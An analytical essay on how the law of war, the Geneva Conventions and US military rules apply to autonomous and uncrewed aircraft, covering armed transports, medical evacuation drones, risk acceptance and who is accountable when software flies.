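The directive lists the timing of an attack among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, provided an operator keeps control over which targets it attacks. Software could therefore decide when to release the missiles from an aircraft with nobody aboard. Three senior officials normally have to approve the development of a weapon that selects its own targets, and three have to approve its fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Wilsbach called the missiles "networked", but Cox does not report how they would choose or share targets.

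A lost link also matters more when the aircraft is armed. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. A drone carrying rations can still deliver them two hours late, but one carrying missiles should return without firing them, because a ferry may now be where the warship was.

The directive does not define "unarmed". A commander could judge by the load, in which case the same C-17 would be outside the directive when carrying rations and inside it when carrying missiles. However, the directive covers design and testing as well as use, and the flight software would be the same with either load. If the Air Force ever removed the pilots from such an aircraft, it would be wise to test the software to the weapons standard from the start.

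There is also dispute over how much of the software counts as part of the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that using AI only for navigation does not necessarily make a system an autonomous weapon, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system. Software that only flies the C-17 to its release point would probably not matter under the ICRC's approach, but a planning tool in the air operations centre that matched missiles, aircraft and targets might need a weapons review under CSIS's.

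Arming some C-17s hardly changes the legal position of the others, because the law of war already allows an enemy to attack a military transport carrying rations. But an enemy who can't tell armed C-17s from those carrying patients has a stronger reason to shoot at both.

### How the Geneva Conventions protect medical aircraft

Under Article 36 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, a medical aircraft is one used exclusively to remove the wounded and sick and to carry medical staff and equipment. It must display the red cross or another recognised emblem, together with its national colours, on its lower, upper and side surfaces. The enemy may not attack it while it flies at heights and times and on routes that both sides have agreed. Unless they agree otherwise, it may not fly over enemy territory, and it must obey every order to land. After an inspection, it may continue with its passengers.

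Opposing armies seldom negotiate a route for each flight. Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977, therefore makes protection depend on where the aircraft is:

- **Over land or sea its own side controls:** the enemy has to respect it without any agreement. The Protocol still suggests notifying the enemy if the aircraft will come within range of ground-based missiles.
- **Where the two sides are in contact, or control is unclear:** full protection needs an agreement. Without one the aircraft flies at its own risk, though the enemy has to respect it after recognising what it is.
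- **Over land or sea the enemy controls:** it needs prior agreement. If it strays there, the enemy should make reasonable efforts to order it down and give it time to comply before attacking.

China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it. In 1987 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said his government supported the principle of protecting known medical aircraft but not all the detailed rules. An American medical aircraft over friendly water without an agreed route therefore has a weaker claim to protection under the 1949 text than a Ukrainian one has under the Protocol.

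The Protocol also bars medical aircraft from carrying ordinary cargo or able-bodied troops, gathering intelligence or seeking any military advantage. The only weapons they may carry are light weapons for medical staff to defend themselves and their patients, and small arms taken from the wounded. A C-17 armed with palletized cruise missiles could carry patients, but it could not be a medical aircraft on that flight.

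Most US Air Force patients already fly without this status. The service once used C-9 jets marked with a red cross solely for medical evacuation, but it retired them from that work in the 2000s. It now uses transports and tankers that also fly other missions and normally don't display a red cross.

### Medical aircraft with nobody at the controls

The Protocol's definition includes any means of transport, permanent or temporary, that a competent authority controls and has assigned exclusively to medical transportation. Carrying a wounded soldier is medical transportation even if nobody treats him on the way. The definition does not require a pilot or a medic, so on a literal reading an uncrewed aircraft can qualify. A 2009 manual on air warfare, published by international lawyers after a project based at Harvard, likewise refers to "any aircraft" that a force assigns exclusively to this work.

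A stricter reading starts from the duties that come with protected status. Both treaties assume that someone can receive and obey an order to land. If a drone has lost its link, its supervisor cannot pass on the order, and the drone may not recognise the signal when a fighter pilot rocks his wings. A lawyer could argue that an aircraft unable to obey has no claim to protection. The more persuasive reading is that the drone is still a medical aircraft, but that the enemy may treat its failure to land as a refusal, which puts the soldier inside in danger for something he cannot control.

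If designers had the drone listen on an emergency frequency and land when told to, anyone with a radio could bring it down, including people who did not intend to let it continue. If it accepted only orders with a secret code, the enemy, who has a legal right to order it to land, would not have the code. The two sides could agree on a signal beforehand, as they can agree on a route, but a force that trusted its enemy that much might be able to send a helicopter instead of a drone.

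Cameras are another problem. A medical aircraft may carry equipment intended solely for navigation, communication or identification, which should cover a camera used to find the landing site. If a drone sends the video to its unit and an intelligence officer uses it to locate enemy guns, that use breaks the rule. The same could happen with a camera on a crewed helicopter, but many drones send video back routinely. The unit would need to restrict the video to those supervising the flight.

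The 2009 manual accepts flares and other devices that deflect an attack, while the Protocol's list of permitted weapons does not mention them. The jammers on Ukraine's StarGate resemble flares when they stop an attacking drone from hitting the patient. If they also jam every Russian drone along the route just before an assault, Ukraine is using the flight for military advantage.

### Wounded soldiers on a cargo drone's return trip

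A drone that brings supplies to an island garrison and leaves with a wounded soldier may not qualify for protection as a medical aircraft, because that status requires exclusively medical use. Generator parts for a clinic might count as medical equipment, but rations and ammunition do not.

The Protocol allows temporary medical transports if they do only medical work for the whole of a limited period. The flight home could count as such a period. The commander would record the change of role, troops would remove all other cargo and attach the emblem, and the drone would carry only the wounded until it landed. The opposing argument is that a drone used for daily supply runs remains a supply drone even when it carries the wounded for an hour. The text fits the lenient reading better because it sets no minimum length for the period. However, a force could easily abuse that reading, so an enemy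 who saw the drone deliver ammunition an hour earlier may not trust the red cross on its side.

Leaving the emblem on for the outward flight would be worse. A force that delivers ammunition under a red cross misuses the emblem and gives the enemy a reason to doubt every other red cross.

A force may lawfully carry its wounded in an unmarked military aircraft, including a drone, but it gives up the special protection of medical aircraft. The enemy may then attack the drone as military equipment, though it still may not target the wounded soldier himself. The Geneva Conventions' duty to take all possible measures to collect the wounded is a good argument for flying anyway.

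Lawyers disagree about how much weight an attacker must give to the presence of a wounded soldier on a drone. The ICRC holds that an attacker has to weigh the expected harm to wounded soldiers, as he would for civilians, against the military value of the attack. Under the US Defense Department's law-of-war manual, attackers should take feasible precautions to spare the wounded but need not include them in that weighing. The dispute matters to the soldier only if the enemy knows he is aboard. Announcing his presence over the radio might save him, but it might also reveal the drone's location.

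### Patient movement rules and the Pentagon's AI policy

Orders settle some questions that the treaties leave open. A 2018 Defense Department instruction on patient movement organises the system at a level above the individual services, with US Transportation Command as the single manager for moving patients worldwide. The instruction and the Air Force's requirement for medical aircrew leave casualty evacuation largely to commanders.

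NATO's medical doctrine makes clinical need the main basis for deciding who moves, when and how. It also sets times for treatment, known as 10-1-2: first aid for bleeding and breathing within ten minutes, advanced emergency care within one hour and surgery within two. These times give commanders a reason to use a drone when a helicopter would take four hours, but the doctrine also treats medical evacuation as a medically supervised process. NATO's forward evacuation standard calls for care in flight but allows exceptions. Each ally has to adopt these standards and can attach reservations, so a German and an American commander at the same airstrip may be under different orders.

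| Decision | Does a rule require a person? | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting targets for palletised missiles | Yes, unless the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon | Department order |
| Choosing who gets treatment first | No, but only medical urgency may decide | Treaty |
| Landing a medical aircraft when the enemy orders it | No, but the aircraft has to obey | Treaty |
| Clearing a patient for aeromedical evacuation | Yes, a validating flight surgeon | Service order |
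| Giving care during casualty evacuation | No | Commander's choice |
| Accepting the risk of a flight | Yes, at a set level of command | Service order |
| Handling the aircraft | Usually, though authorities can approve exceptions | Service order or civil regulation |
| Ranking cargo and assigning aircraft | Staff do it now | Procedure and custom |

These are American rules, apart from the treaties. The last row is the easiest to automate legally, even though a wrong priority can kill.

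The Pentagon's general AI policy covers unarmed aircraft, because its five ethical principles of 2020 apply to both combat and non-combat uses. Under these principles, staff remain responsible for the AI they develop or use, and engineers must make it possible to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Switching off such a system on an uncrewed transport aircraft is not always safe, however, because the aircraft still has to land.

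A 2021 memorandum added six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the head of the review, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February.

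A Pentagon instruction on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes, and that a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. If an AI tool rewrote part of an uncrewed transport's landing software, an engineer would have to approve the change, but the rule would not require anyone to approve each landing.

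NSPM-11 makes commanders personally accountable, as Small Wars Journal (2026) notes. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, ties that accountability to rules on Americans' privacy and civil liberties, so it is not a general rule about who is responsible when a cargo drone crashes.

National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army ordered autonomous units for supply work on 1 October and wants resupply boats by fiscal 2028. A short equivalent of Directive 3000.09 for such unarmed craft could specify which changes to a mission need a person's approval and who may grant an exception.

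### Who may accept the risk of a flight

Armed forces accept risk when they approve a type of aircraft and again when they send one on a mission. To assess the risk of a type, American engineers use Military Standard 882E, which applies to transports as well as weapons and combines how severe an accident would be with how likely it is. Normally, only the service's top acquisition official can accept the highest risks, while lower-ranking officials can accept smaller ones. A representative of the aircraft's users must also agree to the more serious risks. The standard requires the most thorough testing for software that controls dangerous equipment without any chance for a person to intervene.

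In US Army aviation, approval for a single mission typically comes from a company commander if the risk is low and from a general if it is extremely high. The Air Force's thresholds vary by command and unit. In the earlier example, a squadron officer might approve the C-130's cargo run, but landing at an unfamiliar strip under missile threat could need a colonel's approval.

Cargo drones would strain this system because each flight carries little risk on its own. Suppose a major may accept a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a drone, and he approves 300 flights. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. That risk is acceptable if the drones carry rations. If each drone brings a casualty back, he has accepted about a one-in-four chance that a wounded soldier dies in a crash, without anyone more senior having considered it. A standing permission should therefore need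 approval from an officer with the authority to accept the combined risk of all the flights.

The pilot in command has limited grounds for refusing an order. American service members have to obey lawful orders, and danger alone does not make an order unlawful. The pilot's authority over safety lets her refuse to land on a strip that is too short for the aircraft's weight. If a colonel has knowingly accepted the risk from missiles, the pilot can tell him about a launcher he overlooked, but she cannot refuse just because she disagrees with him. She should refuse a plainly illegal order, such as one to carry ammunition in an aircraft marked with a red cross.

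Engineers can build some legal and operational limits into a drone's software. A drone can reject a runway that is too short for it, even if a senior officer orders it to use that runway. But it will not detect ammunition in a crate marked as bandages, so someone on the ground needs the authority to stop the flight. The person who loads the drone is usually best placed to do this.

A remote supervisor can also be pilot in command, as on the Caravan flights. If she is pilot in command of five drones at once, she has formal authority over all five but much less time to exercise it for each than a pilot flying one aircraft.

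### Who answers when software flies

Suppose a cargo drone carrying a wounded soldier descends towards a blocked runway. The software gives the supervisor eight seconds to confirm the landing. While dealing with another drone, she glances at a picture that shows no obstacle and approves. The drone crashes, the soldier dies, and the log records her name and the exact time of her approval.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a supervisor in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the supervisor takes the blame and protects the designers and the organisation. This is a danger in air mobility because the rules often meet the demand for accountability by putting somebody's name on the approval. An investigator who starts from the log will find the supervisor first and may not look much further.

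Some writers fear that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some automated systems do. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes an accountability gap for weapons that keep learning after deployment, since they may no longer behave as they did when officials approved them. An aircraft that updated its own landing software during a war would raise the same problem. The simplest solution is to forbid such updates between approvals, though the aircraft would then adapt more slowly.

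The main reply is that people made decisions well before the eight seconds. A commander chose to send the drone, gave the supervisor five aircraft and accepted a landing procedure that depended on her. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) lists several ways to keep people accountable, including limits built into the design and oversight throughout a system's life. Both involve decisions that somebody had time to think about.

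American military law can hold some of those people criminally liable. Article 110 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence to negligently hazard a military aircraft or let somebody else do so, even if the offender is not aboard. A commander who sent drones to a runway he knew their sensors could not assess might also be guilty of dereliction of duty. The older doctrine of command responsibility fits less well because it applies to commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and software is not a subordinate who can commit a crime.

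A commander's responsibility is harder to judge when circumstances change after the order is given. Just Security describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks and breaks the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible. The same doubt arises if a lost-link instruction sends a patient to an airfield that has since been captured. An expiry time on the instruction would at least show how old the commander was willing to let the information behind it become.

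A person can be responsible for a decision made with imperfect information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners all indicated that the targets were the enemy, and he authorised his men to fire. Two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He had been misled, but he could have held fire or asked another question, whereas the supervisor with eight seconds to act could do little more than press a button.

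A fair division of responsibility would hold each person accountable for what they could have changed. The supervisor is responsible if she ignored a clear warning that she had enough time to act on. The commander is responsible for the number of aircraft he gave her, the route and the limits. The officials who approved the drone are responsible if they knew that its sensors missed obstacles and did not tell the commander. To assign responsibility this way, the service has to keep records of the software version, the warnings on the screen and the signed risk decision, as well as who pressed the button.

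In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter crash that drowned its co-pilot, the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over faulty designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Under the *Feres* rule of 1950, American service members generally can't sue their own government for injuries connected with their service. A dead soldier's family could therefore receive military benefits but have no one to sue. A published investigation that covers the commander's decisions as well as the supervisor's may be the family's only public account of why the soldier died.
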